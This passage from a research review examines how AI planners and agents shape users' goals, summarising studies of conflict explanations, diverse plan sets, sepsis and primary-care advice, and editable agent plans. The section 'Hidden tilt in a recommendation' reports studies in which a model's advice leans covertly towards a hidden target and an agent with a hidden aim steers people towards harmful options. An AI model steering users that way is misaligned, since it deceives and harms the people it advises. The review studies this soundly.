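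These are therefore fixed-goal studies, and the payment discouraged the change that the tool was supposed to support. Eifler and colleagues motivate the design with a person who thinks a property is important, discovers that it rules out many others, and reconsiders how much it matters. A participant who did this would have earned less unless her new priorities matched the researchers' numbers. The researchers point out that an existing algorithm could have found the best plan directly from those numbers, but they were testing whether the explanations helped people understand the conflicts.

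Neither the planner nor the explanations used the utilities. This kept the software from favouring the profitable goals, but it also means that nobody tested the explanations with a planner that favours some goals over others. If a travel planner kept proposing museum days, a list of conflicts might help a visitor notice what she was giving up for them, or it might only help her fit more around them.

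Eifler and Hoffmann suggested a more natural test, in which students would plan their own courses for the next term. Researchers could give the students different draft timetables and let only some of them ask for explanations of conflicts, then measure how much the drafts influence students' goals as well as how good the final plans are. If explanations help students keep their own objectives, the draft should have less effect on the goals of those who can ask about conflicts.

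### Choosing how much of each goal

A plan property is either true or false, but many trade-offs are matters of degree. A robot can take a slightly longer route to be somewhat safer. *Design and Evaluation of Adverb Palette* (Shaikh and Goodrich, 2017) compared four displays for expressing such a choice. The task was to send a robot across a city "quickly" (by a short route), "stealthily" (out of sight of enemies) and "safely" (away from buildings).

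An algorithm first found the Pareto-optimal paths, and three of the four displays let users choose among them by setting a mixture of the three goals. In the palette, each goal had a colour, and users mixed the colours like paint. The slider values always added up to 100, so raising one lowered the others. The prism was a coloured triangle in which every point stood for a different mixture. In the fourth display, waypoints, users drew their own path and saw how it compared with the best and worst computed paths.

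Each of the 24 participants used all four displays. They received written commands, such as to send the robot by a quick and safe path, and chose a path to match. The researchers represented both the command and the participant's choice as lists of weights, *h* and *p*, and measured accuracy by how closely the two pointed in the same direction:

accuracy = (*h* · *p*) / (|*h*| |*p*|)

| Display | Accuracy | Time to answer | Workload |
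|---|---|---|---|
| Palette | At least 90% | About the same as sliders | Lowest, with sliders |
| Sliders | At least 90% | About the same as palette | Lowest, with palette |
| Prism | At least 90% | Longer | Higher |
| Waypoints | Significantly lower | Longest | Highest |

Participants rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The palette and sliders did not differ significantly on any of the six. The prism scored worse than the palette on all of them except time pressure. Participants also ranked the palette as the easiest display to use. Tasks with more goals to balance and more obstacles took longer and required more effort but did not reduce accuracy.

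Users can reach an accuracy of about 90% with poorly chosen weights. The displays started with equal weights on all three goals. If the command is to be quick and safe, the ideal weights are (0.5, 0, 0.5), and the starting weights already score 82%. Someone who chose (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) would score 94% while putting a fifth of the weight on stealth, which wasn't part of the command.

Still, this experiment comes closer than the conflict studies to measuring whether an interface preserves an objective. The participants knew what the commander wanted, and the researchers could check whether the resulting path reflected it. A display that distorted the goal would have made the robot pursue a different one, even though nobody had changed their mind. But the goal was the commander's, so the results can't show how well the displays work for people who are still deciding what they want.

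Waypoints gave users the most freedom, letting them draw paths the algorithm had not proposed. They were also the least accurate and the most tiring to use, probably because users had to find a route and balance the goals at the same time. The other displays limited users to the computed paths, so they didn't have to find a route themselves. These displays also rescaled each goal so that the worst path scored 0 and the best scored 1. If every path were almost equally safe, the safety slider would still run from 0 to 100, and a user could unknowingly give up a lot of speed for a negligible gain in safety.

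### Who writes the list

Shaikh and Goodrich chose the three goals, and the researchers in the Eifler experiments wrote the lists of properties. Neither kind of display can show a trade-off with anything missing from its list.

In the delivery example, suppose nobody had written down property 8, the shared truck for packages 0 and 2. Three of the ten conflicts would disappear, including {7, 8}. If the user enforced properties 1, 6 and 9 and asked about the road, she would learn that the truck could avoid it without giving up any other property on the list. The next plan would separate the two packages, and she might not find out until they arrived. An incomplete list can therefore make a harmful change appear to have no drawbacks.

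Whoever writes the list also decides which goals are hard. If a museum and a long lunch are both soft goals, the tool reports that they conflict, and the visitor can drop the museum. If the museum is a hard goal, the tool reports the lunch alone as a conflict, and the explanation doesn't mention the museum.

In the full version of the 2020 tool, users defined the properties and could add more as they noticed new concerns. They either wrote them in a formal logic or filled in templates prepared by a domain expert, such as "truck T uses the road between A and B". The simplified version for lay users had a fixed list, partly because finding all the conflicts can take a long time and their number can grow exponentially with the number of properties. The researchers therefore computed every conflict before the experiments, which they could do only if users didn't add properties.

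That is a serious restriction for people who, like the students in *Generating Objectives*, don't think of everything that matters to them at the start. *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (2026) found a similar problem in trip planning, where AI systems narrowed the options using the preferences travellers had given, without allowing for others they might discover later. The travellers also lost track of their requests as they added and changed them, and ended up with contradictory plans. Automatic conflict checks could have caught those contradictions, but they would need to accept new goals throughout the conversation.

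### Answers from a language model

Language models can keep the list of goals open by letting people describe new ones in their own words. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, added a chat interface to the conflict tool. GPT-4.1-mini interprets the user's questions and phrases the answers, while conventional algorithms still find the plans and the conflicts. The language model can also turn a request such as "never bring kids shopping" into a formal property, but it can only use the objects and relations in the planner's model of the problem. A planner that represents places and times but not tiredness could not accept "I don't want to feel rushed" as a goal.

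The researchers switched off this feature in their experiment so that everyone would solve the same problem. They compared 66 people who used the chat with 65 who chose from fixed questions and received template answers. Participants had 15 minutes to choose among 19 family activities with 224 conflicts. Each activity again had a fixed utility, and the highest possible total was 27. The best solution left out a parent's drink with friends, even though it had one of the highest utilities, so anyone who started with the most valuable activities and kept them risked missing the best solution.

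| | Chat | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility reached | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Reached the maximum of 27 | 10 of 66 | 9 of 65 |
| Average time | 13.9 minutes | 14.0 minutes |
| Questions asked per person | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The difference in utility was not significant. People found the chat more helpful, but this is weak evidence that it helped them more. In the chat group, those who asked more questions reached higher utilities (r = 0.33), but more motivated participants may have both asked more questions and reached higher utilities. The experiment had no group without explanations because the 2022 study had already made that comparison.

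The chat also introduced new ways to influence what people choose. Users in an early trial struggled to think of questions, so the researchers had the model suggest some, and 61.7% of the questions people asked came from its suggestions. One frequent suggestion was to ask whether more goals would fit alongside the current ones. This helps users fill a plan, but it doesn't prompt them to reconsider the goals already in it. A user who began with the drink could keep adding activities around it without asking what she was giving up for it.

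The model also chooses which conflicts to mention. The template interface lists them all, which is unwieldy when there are many, whereas the chat can summarise them. In one worked example from the researchers' instructions to the model, five activities cannot all go ahead, and there are four minimal ways to resolve the conflicts.

| Give up | Keep |
|---|---|
| Alice's outing, cooking lunch | Basketball, homework, laundry |
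| Basketball, Alice's outing, laundry | Homework, cooking lunch |
| Basketball, homework, cooking lunch | Alice's outing, laundry |
| Homework, cooking lunch, laundry | Basketball, Alice's outing |

The choice depends on what the family values. But the example answer lists the conflicts and then suggests that giving up lunch would resolve some of them. A follow-up adds that also dropping Alice's outing would resolve the rest. That is the shortest solution, and a parent in a hurry might well take it. A family that cared most about eating together would need the second row, which the answer never mentions. Fouilhé and colleagues note that designers can use such examples to teach the model which explanations to select. They checked 100 of the model's interpretations of questions and found 91 correct, but did not check whether its summaries were accurate.

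Other recent systems give the model a larger part in resolving conflicts. *A Negotiation-Aware Hybrid LLM Framework for Intent Interpretation and Service Discovery* (2026) describes one in which the model writes several ways to relax the conflicting requirements and the user picks one for each conflict. The user makes the final choice, but only among the sacrifices the model offers. *AWARE-US* (2026) goes further by having a language model estimate how much each constraint matters to the user, because a conflict set does not show which one they would rather give up. The software then relaxes the least important constraints until it finds something that fits. The user doesn't have to read any conflicts, but if the estimate is wrong, the system gives up something they cared about without asking them.

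## Experiments that offer several plans instead of one

People can see from a list of conflicts what they would have to give up, but they still have to imagine the resulting plan. A planner can instead show several finished plans for people to compare. People keep the choice of objectives only if the plans differ in ways that matter to them. Experiments have mostly tested whether extra options improve decisions or change how many people follow the advice.

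### How a planner makes plans differ

A planner that knows nothing about someone's preferences can look for plans that are far apart. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2011), in *Planning with Partial Preference Models*, measure how far apart two plans are by comparing their parts. If *A*(*p*) is the set of actions in plan *p*, the distance between plans *p* and *q* is

δ(*p*, *q*) = 1 − |*A*(*p*) ∩ *A*(*q*)| / |*A*(*p*) ∪ *A*(*q*)|

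One way to measure the distance between two plans is to take all the actions that appear in either and calculate the fraction that appear in only one. Two plans with the same actions are 0 apart, and two with no actions in common are 1 apart. The same formula works for causal links, which record that one action makes another possible, such as buying a ticket before visiting a museum. Another measure compares the states a person passes through, such as where she is and how much money she has left after each step. These measures can disagree. In one of the researchers' examples, two plans have no actions in common, so their action distance is 1, but their state distance is 0.72.

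The planner then looks for *k* plans that are all at least a distance *d* apart. Nguyen and colleagues found that searching for the plans one after another solved many more test problems than searching for them all at once. But each new plan has to be far enough from all the earlier ones, so the first plan limits what the others can be.

The method assumes that a person is less likely to value two plans equally if their parts differ. If so, offering plans with different parts improves her chances of seeing one she likes. Suppose there are five plans: two she likes best, two she likes less and one she likes least. A random pair that she likes equally includes one of her two favourites half the time, compared with three-quarters of the time for a random pair that she likes unequally.

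The assumption can fail even in a small example.

| Day in the city | Actions | Sights | Hours of rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cathedral and museum | Tram to the cathedral, cathedral, museum, lunch at the market | 2 | 0 |
| Castle and gallery | Bus to the castle, castle, gallery, lunch at the station | 2 | 0 |
| Cathedral and park | Tram to the cathedral, cathedral, lunch at the market, two hours in the park | 1 | 2 |

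The museum day and the castle day share no actions, so they are 1 apart. The museum day and the park day share three of the five actions that appear in either, so they are 0.4 apart. If the planner starts with the museum day and requires a distance of at least 0.5, it can add the castle day but not the park day. The visitor sees two days with entirely different steps, but both give her two sights and no rest. The planner leaves out the park day, the only one with rest, because its steps are too similar to the museum day's.

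Later planners compare the features of plans directly. *Behaviour Planning* (2024) lets a modeller divide the possible plans into a grid, where plans in the same box share the chosen features. If the features are sights and rest, the museum and castle days fall into the same box. *From Stories to Cities to Games* (2026) describes a method that finds a plan, rules out every plan in the same box and repeats until it has enough plans. Starting from the museum day, it would skip the castle day and could offer the park day. *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* (2023) similarly argues that a distance measure should use the information a human modeller would use to tell plans apart.

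Someone still has to choose the features, just as someone has to list the goals for a conflict display. In *Diverse Planning with Simulators via Linear Temporal Logic* (2025), a domain expert sets up the grid's dimensions and the end user picks from the resulting plans.

### Choosing a few plans that cover a trade-off

Sometimes the planner knows which features matter to a person but not how much each one matters. For this case, Nguyen and colleagues judge a set of plans by how well people with different priorities could do by choosing from it. If *w* is the weight a person puts on time, her score for a plan is

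*V* = *w* · time + (1 − *w*) · cost

Lower scores are better. For each value of *w*, she picks the plan in the set with the lowest score, and the measure averages these scores over all values of *w*. The researchers' example has seven plans, and the table shows the averages for some sets of them when every value of *w* is equally likely.

| Plans offered (time, cost) | Average score |
|---|---|
| (12, 5) | 8.50 |
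| (12, 5) and (10, 12) | 8.28 |
| (12, 5) and (4, 25) | 7.36 |
| (12, 5), (7, 15) and (4, 25) | 7.32 |

Adding a fast, expensive plan to the slow, cheap one improves the average by 1.14 points, while adding another fairly slow plan improves it by only 0.22. Once people can choose either extreme, a third plan makes almost no difference. This fits the coverage condition from the formal models, which is that a short list can serve many people if it spans what they might want.

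*Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026), a theoretical paper, similarly argues that offering several recommendations can reduce the bias that a single one introduces when people's preferences differ. It also warns that very large sets can overload people and lead to worse decisions. The average score in the table leaves out the effort of comparing plans, so adding a plan can never make it worse. Finding out whether the comparison is worth the effort requires an experiment with people.

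### One recommendation or several in sepsis care

Doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors decide better with one AI recommendation or with a list of them.

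Their AI system finds 100 similar past patients and ranks twelve treatments by the share of those patients who died in hospital after each one. In the records of 6,928 patients, the system's top choices were associated with better outcomes than the original doctors' decisions, but this advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case. The researchers chose six complex cases for a preregistered experiment, so the physicians would often receive poor advice.

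The 228 US critical care physicians each decided on four to six cases. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one kind of advice:

- the treatment with the lowest estimated risk of death;
- two or three low-risk treatments to consider;
- one to three high-risk treatments to avoid.

Every physician also decided one randomly chosen case without advice. Five sepsis experts had rated the 14 to 16 possible treatments for each case, and a decision counted as optimal if the chosen treatment had the highest rating.

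| Advice | Optimal decisions | Expected if physicians always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| None | 47.1% | Not applicable |

After correction for multiple comparisons, a single recommendation led to significantly better decisions than options to avoid (p = 0.002). Its advantage over options to consider was not significant (p = 0.14). None of the three kinds of advice differed significantly from no advice, although a single recommendation came closest (p = 0.077). The results therefore don't establish that a single recommendation is better than a list of options, but they give no sign that the list helped.

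The researchers had planned to analyse the experts' full seven-point ratings, but switched to the share of optimal decisions because it was easier to interpret. The planned analysis also found a significant difference only between one recommendation and options to avoid, with weaker evidence (p = 0.049). In a supplementary analysis that counted "good enough" treatments as well as optimal ones and adjusted for the quality of the advice, one recommendation did significantly better than options to consider (p = 0.042) and no advice (p = 0.008). Because this was one of several alternative analyses, the result supports running another experiment more than it supports preferring single recommendations.

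### What the physicians did with the advice

Physicians who received one recommendation made far more optimal decisions than they would have by always following it. Sivaraman and colleagues attribute this to "advice adaptation". Physicians who disagreed with the recommendation often moved to a nearby treatment, for example by accepting the recommended fluids but changing the vasopressors.

When the single recommendation was good, physicians chose a neighbouring treatment 21.3% of the time, compared with 48.7% without advice. When it was poor, they did so 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% without advice, although this increase was not significant by itself. The two effects differed significantly, which suggests that physicians could partly distinguish good advice from bad, even though they accepted some bad recommendations outright.

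Physicians given a list of options adapted the advice less than those given a single recommendation. When the listed treatments were poor, physicians chose them in 17.8% of decisions, compared with 1.8% without advice. In written comments, seven physicians said the AI had made them think harder or reconsider, and five of them were in the single-recommendation group. Six complained about divergent suggestions, and five of them had received a list of options. One wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence."

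A simpler display may have left physicians more time to think about the patient. That would weaken the case for using several plans to encourage reflection. But the researchers had already collected the data when they added the analysis of how closely physicians followed the advice, and the comments come from only a few people, so this explanation needs its own test.

The share of decisions that matched a treatment the AI had mentioned rose with both kinds of positive advice:

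| Advice | Without advice | With advice | Increase | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | 8.0% | 26.8% | 18.8 points | 3.4 |
| Options to consider | 15.6% | 38.5% | 22.9 points | 2.5 |

The larger increase for the list doesn't show that the list had more influence, because a decision could match only one treatment in the first row but any of two or three in the second. Physicians who saw no advice were about twice as likely to choose a treatment on the list as the single recommended one. When the increase is measured as a ratio, the single recommendation appears more influential. A fairer comparison would count the same treatment in both groups, such as the one with the lowest estimated risk, which appeared in both kinds of advice. Weight on advice can't be calculated here, because the physicians gave no initial answer and a treatment is not a single number.

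Neither percentage measures influence over goals, because the AI ranked every treatment by the same objective, reducing the risk of death in hospital. Three physicians said they wanted the AI to consider goals besides survival. One of the six patients had advanced pancreatic cancer and wanted aggressive treatment so that he could go home and spend time with his family. A list designed around his objectives might have compared his chances of survival with his chances of getting home soon. The experiment didn't test such a list, so its results are stronger evidence against listing several ways to reach one goal than against showing people different trade-offs.

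### When more options increase the pull

A trial with family doctors found a clearer effect of offering more than one option. Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, gave 402 US doctors two cases, each with an existing treatment plan. One group could keep the plan or switch to a single alternative, while the other group had two or more alternatives. The researchers wrote the alternatives without AI.

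Doctors chose an alternative in 44.0% of decisions when they had one alternative and in 62.1% when they had at least two. The effect was larger in a case about back pain, where the existing plan was to prescribe more of an opioid.

| Alternatives to the opioid | Doctors who chose an alternative |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30.5% |
| 2 | 55.2% |
| 3 | 58.8% |
| 4 | 55.2% |

If the doctors had chosen at random, the share would have risen from 50% with one alternative to 80% with four. Instead, it rose sharply with the second alternative and then levelled off, so random choice does not explain the pattern.

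The alternatives were all anti-inflammatory drugs with similar risks and benefits. Altinger and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have grouped them into one category and taken the number of drugs in it as an implicit recommendation. If so, a longer list can steer people more strongly than a short one. Similarly, a travel planner that offers four plans for a day, one for cafés and three for museums, may make museums seem like the normal choice.

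This result contradicts a well-known 1995 experiment by Redelmeier and Shafir, in which the share of doctors who chose an alternative to the existing plan fell from 47% to 28% when they had two alternatives instead of one. They thought the harder decision had made doctors stay with the existing plan. Altinger and colleagues included an updated version of the same case, about a patient with hip pain, and found a rise from 57.5% to 67.8%. Their trial is stronger evidence because it was preregistered and drew doctors from 46 states, but the disagreement suggests that the effect of a second alternative depends on details of the case.

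Altinger and colleagues told the doctors in their trial that there was no single right answer, so switching more often was not necessarily an improvement. The sepsis experiment could measure the quality of decisions because experts had rated every treatment. Its participants made about as many optimal decisions with the list of options as with no advice.

The results may differ because the family doctors' alternatives all pointed in the same direction, while the sepsis options sometimes conflicted. Similar options are easy to use but push people towards whatever the options have in common. Options that represent different priorities leave more of the decision to the person, who then has to work harder to make it. Confirming this explanation would require an experiment that varies the number of options and their similarity separately, and none has yet done so.

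*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) varied how many AI advisers people consulted on tasks such as predicting whether someone would reoffend, and found no consistent change in how much people relied on the advice. But those tasks had a correct answer, and the advisers offered judgements, not plans.

### The order of the options

A planner that shows several plans has to put one of them first. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested how order affected 278 people judging products for a friend. Participants read a product description, then either Amazon's AI summary of the customer reviews or some of the reviews themselves, and then the other. They rated the product after each step.

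The first source participants saw, whether the AI summary or the reviews, anchored their opinion. Reviews could still change the opinion of someone who had read the summary first, but the summary had less influence on people who had already read the reviews. Participants said they found reviews more helpful and often underestimated how much the summary had affected them. This suggests that asking people whether a planner's first proposal influenced them would not be a reliable way to find out whether it did.

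Order seems to matter less when people can see all the options together. In *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025), participants chose 10 to 15 items from a catalogue of 150 films, books or podcasts. Some saw the catalogue in random order, and others saw it sorted by ChatGPT, with or without information about them. The order made almost no difference to how unusual or varied their choices were. Similarly, in the shopping choices studied in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), an item's position changed people's choices by only 4 percentage points, which was not significant.

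Showing plans side by side may therefore give the first one less of an advantage than showing them in sequence. But these experiments involved products and films, which people can judge quickly. Comparing three full itineraries takes longer, and a tired visitor might read only the first.

AI agents that choose for someone can be far more sensitive to the order of the options. In the same shopping study, GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the first product by 90 percentage points, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the second by 35. *The Default Trap* (2026) reversed the order of a list of accounts and found that agents became 63 to 98 points less likely to pick their usual default. In one combination of model and task, the share picking the default fell from 96.7% to zero. Telling the agents what to prioritise strongly controlled their choices in both orders.

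If a visitor doesn't state a priority and lets an agent choose from her planner's list, the order of the list could determine what kind of day she has.

### When an agent chooses for someone

Matz and colleagues also studied agents that make the choices themselves. They collected the Facebook pages that 1,000 people followed and repeatedly asked GPT-4o to choose between two pages from the same person's list. A generic agent received no information about the person, while a personalised one received their age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts. As a baseline, the researchers picked one page from each pair at random.

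Both agents favoured popular pages, which made people's selections less distinctive. The effect was small, at 0.21 standard deviations with the generic agent and 0.08 with the personalised one. Since each person already followed both pages, the agents only changed which of the person's existing interests were represented.

The personalised agent protected distinctiveness but reduced topical variety by 0.31 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 for the generic agent. An agent that knows someone likes museums can make choices that suit her better than the most popular options, but it may keep choosing museums.

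The catalogue experiment compared agents' selections with those of 348 people and found a similar trade-off. The generic agent's choices were less distinctive than people's own by 2.20 standard deviations, while the personalised agent's were more distinctive by 0.74. But the personalised agent's choices covered a narrower range than the generic agent's. Personalisation can therefore reverse the drift towards popular choices while making each person's selection more uniform.

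These results measure what agents choose, not what people want after living with the choices, but they suggest a problem for planners that generate several plans. A generic planner might offer three versions of the standard tourist day, and a personalised one three versions of the visitor's last trip. Neither list would help her much if she hoped to try something new. A planner could include a plan outside her usual pattern, but it would then have to decide which new interests to suggest.

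### Hidden tilt in a recommendation

AI planners often attach a recommendation to a list of options, and this can sway the user's choice even if the list is balanced. The influence is hardest to notice when the options are closely matched. Suppose a visitor cares equally about quiet and location, and is choosing between a quiet hotel and a central one. A planner could recommend either hotel and give an accurate reason, so she cannot tell from its answer whether something other than her preferences affected the recommendation.

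Li (2026) found in *Same Dangerous Objective, Opposite Advice* that a current AI model's advice on such evenly weighted choices can lean towards a hidden target. The test used one model, fictional choices and no human participants, so it does not show how often this happens in practice or whether people would follow the advice. The experiment by Sabour and colleagues suggests that some would, since an agent with a hidden aim made participants in emotional situations more likely to switch to a harmful option.

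Removing the recommendation would not necessarily remove the bias, because the planner would still select and describe the options. To detect a consistent bias, someone would have to compare the planner's advice across many closely matched choices, but a visitor planning one trip sees only the advice she receives.

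## Experiments that let users edit and approve the plan

A visitor who chooses from a list of plans can have only what the planner put on the list. If she can edit a plan, she can replace a museum visit with an afternoon with a friend. Several recent AI agents let users edit the plan and start only when the user accepts it. Experiments with these agents have measured the quality of the edited plans, people's trust in them and the effort of editing, but not whether people keep their own objectives.

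### What each edit can change

The exchange usually has five steps:

1. The user describes a task.
2. The agent drafts a list of steps.
3. The user adds, deletes, rewords or splits steps. In some systems she can also assign a step to herself.
4. The agent may redraft other steps to fit her changes.
5. She accepts the plan, and the agent carries it out.

Some edits can change what the plan is for, while others normally change only how the agent works.

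| Edit | Changing only the means | Changing an end |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Buy the museum ticket online | Spend an hour with a friend |
| Delete | Drop a reminder to print the ticket | Drop the cathedral |
| Reword | Take tram line 6, not line 4 | Start at 10:30 to have a slow morning |
| Split | Book the museum and the lunch separately | None by itself |
| Reassign | The visitor phones the restaurant herself | None by itself |

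Reassigning a step can still give the visitor a say over goals. If she takes over "choose a restaurant", she decides how much price matters compared with quiet, whereas taking over only the phone call leaves that decision with the planner.

When the AI redrafts a plan after a user's edit, it gets another chance to influence the plan. If an edit in *Cocoa* makes the later steps incoherent, the software removes them and writes new ones. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that also updates the plan after the user's edits, and repeats this until she accepts it. A visitor who corrects the morning's plans may therefore find that the afternoon's have changed too. *Plover* (2026) presents a tool for steering agents that operate graphical interfaces. One participant wanted to change a single step after replanning without accepting the whole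 regenerated plan. The paper recommends showing users a short summary of what has changed.

### Editing good and bad drafts

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. Its 248 participants used an assistant built on the language model GPT-3.5-turbo for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. About half could edit the assistant's draft plan before the assistant started, and the others had to use it as written. Within each half, some participants could check and correct each action as the assistant carried out the plan, while the rest let it run automatically. This made four groups of 60 to 64 people.

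The researchers picked three tasks with a correct draft and three with a flawed one. They rated every plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant it covered everything in the task and included all necessary details. In the last column below, the first score is for the group whose assistant ran automatically, and the second is for the group that also checked its actions.

| Task | Flaw in the draft | Draft | After editing |
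|---|---|---|---|
| Buy euros and sell dollars | Both transactions in one step | 2.0 | 2.3, 2.4 |
| Pay off a credit card | No step to find the full card number | 3.0 | 2.9, 2.9 |
| Book a television repair | An unnecessary last step | 3.0 | 2.7, 2.9 |
| Set and change alarms | None | 5.0 | 4.3, 4.8 |
| Book return flights | None | 5.0 | 4.6, 4.8 |
| Plan a week in Japan | None | 5.0 | 4.7, 4.6 |
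| Average | | 3.8 | 3.6, 3.7 |

The fall in the average was small but statistically significant. Editing significantly improved only the currency plan. It made no significant difference to the credit card plan and significantly worsened the other four, including all three that had been correct.

In the currency task, the assistant could carry out only one action for each main step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Splitting the step solved the problem. Nobody completed the task correctly without editing, compared with 10% and 13% of the two groups that could edit. Most people missed the flaw even though a tutorial had explained the one-action limit.

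In the alarm task, editing reduced the share of correct results from 95% to 75% when the assistant ran automatically, and from 89% to 82% when participants checked its actions.

He and colleagues did not test why people damaged good plans, but their interface may have contributed. Deleting a step also deleted everything nested under it, and some participants asked for an undo function. Participants used the delete button 394 times and the add button 183 times.

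The scoring also made some drop in ratings likely, since a plan that starts at 5 can only keep that score or lose points. The researchers rated plans against a goal they had supplied, and paid a £0.05 bonus for each high-quality plan and each correct result. In the alarm task, for example, the goal was to set Thursday's alarm for 8:00 in the evening. Someone who thought this was a mistake and changed it to the morning would have lost marks, although the same edit might be sensible for their own alarm.

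However, one of the exclusion rules probably made editing look slightly better than it was. The researchers removed four people who produced more than three low-quality plans. Only one of the six drafts was low-quality, so all four must have been in the groups that could edit.

### Trust and workload

Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers called this trust calibrated if someone trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted one with a lower rating. In each of the four groups, 50% or 51% of judgements were calibrated.

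Someone who trusted all six drafts without reading them would also have scored 50%, because three were correct. Many participants came close to this. Between 79% and 97% of those who couldn't edit trusted each flawed draft. One participant who could edit wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

Being able to edit plans didn't make people better at recognising bad ones. In the alarm task, it reduced the share of people whose trust was calibrated, from 94% and 97% in the groups without editing to 80% and 90% in the groups with it. People who knew automatic assistants well were slightly worse at judging whether the final results were correct.

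Participants who could edit the plan also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and less confidence in the plan. The trust results show no sign that this lower confidence made them doubt the flawed plans in particular, which would have been useful.

Checking the assistant's actions while it worked helped with the trip to Japan. The plan included a step that asked the user to choose a route. When the assistant ran automatically, it made this choice itself and often picked an itinerary that did not match the request. Only 3% to 6% of participants got a correct result this way, compared with 22% to 23% when they could check its actions. Editing the plan beforehand would not have caught this problem, because the draft was already correct.

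### Would a better planner change the result?

GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations behind the models of 2026. Half of the drafts were flawed, but the researchers chose which drafts to use, so that proportion isn't evidence of how often GPT-3.5-turbo or a newer model makes mistakes.

The ratings give a rough idea of what might happen with a better planner. Averaged over the two groups that could edit, editing raised the quality of flawed drafts by 0.02 points and lowered that of correct drafts by 0.37. Suppose a better planner gets nine drafts in ten right and these effects stay the same. Editing would then change average quality by

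0.9 × (−0.37) + 0.1 × 0.02 ≈ −0.33

That is nearly twice the loss of about 0.18 points in the experiment. In Aghion and Tirole's model, checking a proposal is likewise worth less when the agent is better.

These effects might differ with a stronger agent. It could carry out two transactions from one step, so nobody would need to split the step. It might also interpret a clumsy edit correctly and ask the user about an edit that contradicted the request. But its remaining mistakes could be harder to spot, and people already missed most of the flaws in the weaker model's plans.

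The estimate also assumes that the planner knows the goal. A better planner may find the fastest route to the cathedral without knowing whether the visitor wants to go there. So editing could still be worthwhile, even if it no longer made the plan serve her original request better.

In a more recent experiment, *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), 24 people tried a prototype that let them plan a spreadsheet task with an AI agent before it began. Planning first changed how they exchanged information with the agent and made them view the collaboration more favorably. Microsoft used the findings when designing the plan mode of Excel Copilot. But liking a tool is weak evidence that it produces better plans. More than 80% of the comments in the experiment by He and colleagues were also positive.

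### Researchers planning their own work

People may edit more carefully when they care about the result. K. J. Kevin Feng, Kevin Pu and their colleagues tested *Cocoa* with researchers who brought open questions from their own projects.

Cocoa puts an AI agent, which runs on GPT-4o, inside the researcher's project document. She highlights a question, and the agent offers several plans. She picks one, edits its steps and assigns each to herself or the agent. She can run the steps one at a time, correct the results and change the rest of the plan. For instance, she might remove irrelevant papers from a search before the agent summarises them.

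In the lab study, 16 researchers in computer science and related fields spent 25 minutes on one question with Cocoa and 25 minutes on another with an ordinary chat interface. Both systems used the same underlying agent. Participants rated each system on a five-point scale, and the study team coded recordings to see how participants spent their time.

| | Chat | Cocoa | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
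| Easy to steer, median rating | 3 | 4 | 0.005 |
| Easy to use, median rating | 4.5 | 4 | 1.0 |
| General usefulness, median rating | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| Time spent planning | 17.4% | 21.5% | 0.33 |
| Time spent changing results or doing steps themselves | 3.1% | 15.2% | Below 0.001 |
| Time spent reading results | 54.1% | 33.6% | Below 0.001 |

No participant found Cocoa harder to steer than the chat. With Cocoa, they spent less time reading and more time making changes, apparently without finding it harder to use. But the study measured ease of use with a single question, and 16 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. Participants had also watched a video about Cocoa and practised with it for about ten minutes beforehand. The study is better evidence that people felt in control than that control took no extra effort.

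It is also unclear which feature gave them this feeling, because the chat had no editable plan, no way to edit results directly and no way to assign steps. Feng and colleagues suggest removing individual features in future experiments to separate their effects.

Participants edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed, or 33%. They reassigned 15, added 12 and deleted 4. They left most of the agent's proposals unchanged. That may mean the proposals were good, but people in the larger experiment left flawed drafts alone too. Nobody independently rated the plans or the resulting research, and the usefulness ratings didn't differ, so there is no sign that Cocoa led to better work in these short sessions.

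### Who keeps the important steps

In an earlier study by the Cocoa team, nine doctoral students said they preferred to do high-level reasoning and synthesis themselves. Cocoa's draft plans therefore assigned such steps to the user. In the lab, however, most participants gave these steps to the agent. Some were curious how it would do, and one said there wasn't time to refine her own steps.

Seven of them then used Cocoa on a real project for a week and kept more of the work for themselves, including making strategic decisions, reading closely and developing core ideas. One participant often kept the last step of a plan because it concerned the project's main innovation. This suggests that a short experiment can exaggerate how much people want to delegate, although seven volunteers are a small group.

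In both studies, participants' objectives also changed during the work. Early results gave them a clearer idea of what they wanted to explore, so they revised their plans. One participant was looking for research on applied interventions when the agent suggested unexpected search terms. She kept most of them because they broadened her thinking about possible solutions. As with CoTrace's records, though, her edits can't show what she would have looked for without the agent.

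Cocoa could also carry one plan's priorities into the next. It used existing plans in the document as examples when it drafted new ones, but did not show the user this. One participant couldn't tell whether the agent had drawn on her other plans. If a researcher accepts a plan that favours recent papers, a later draft might do the same without her asking.

### Reasons for planning together

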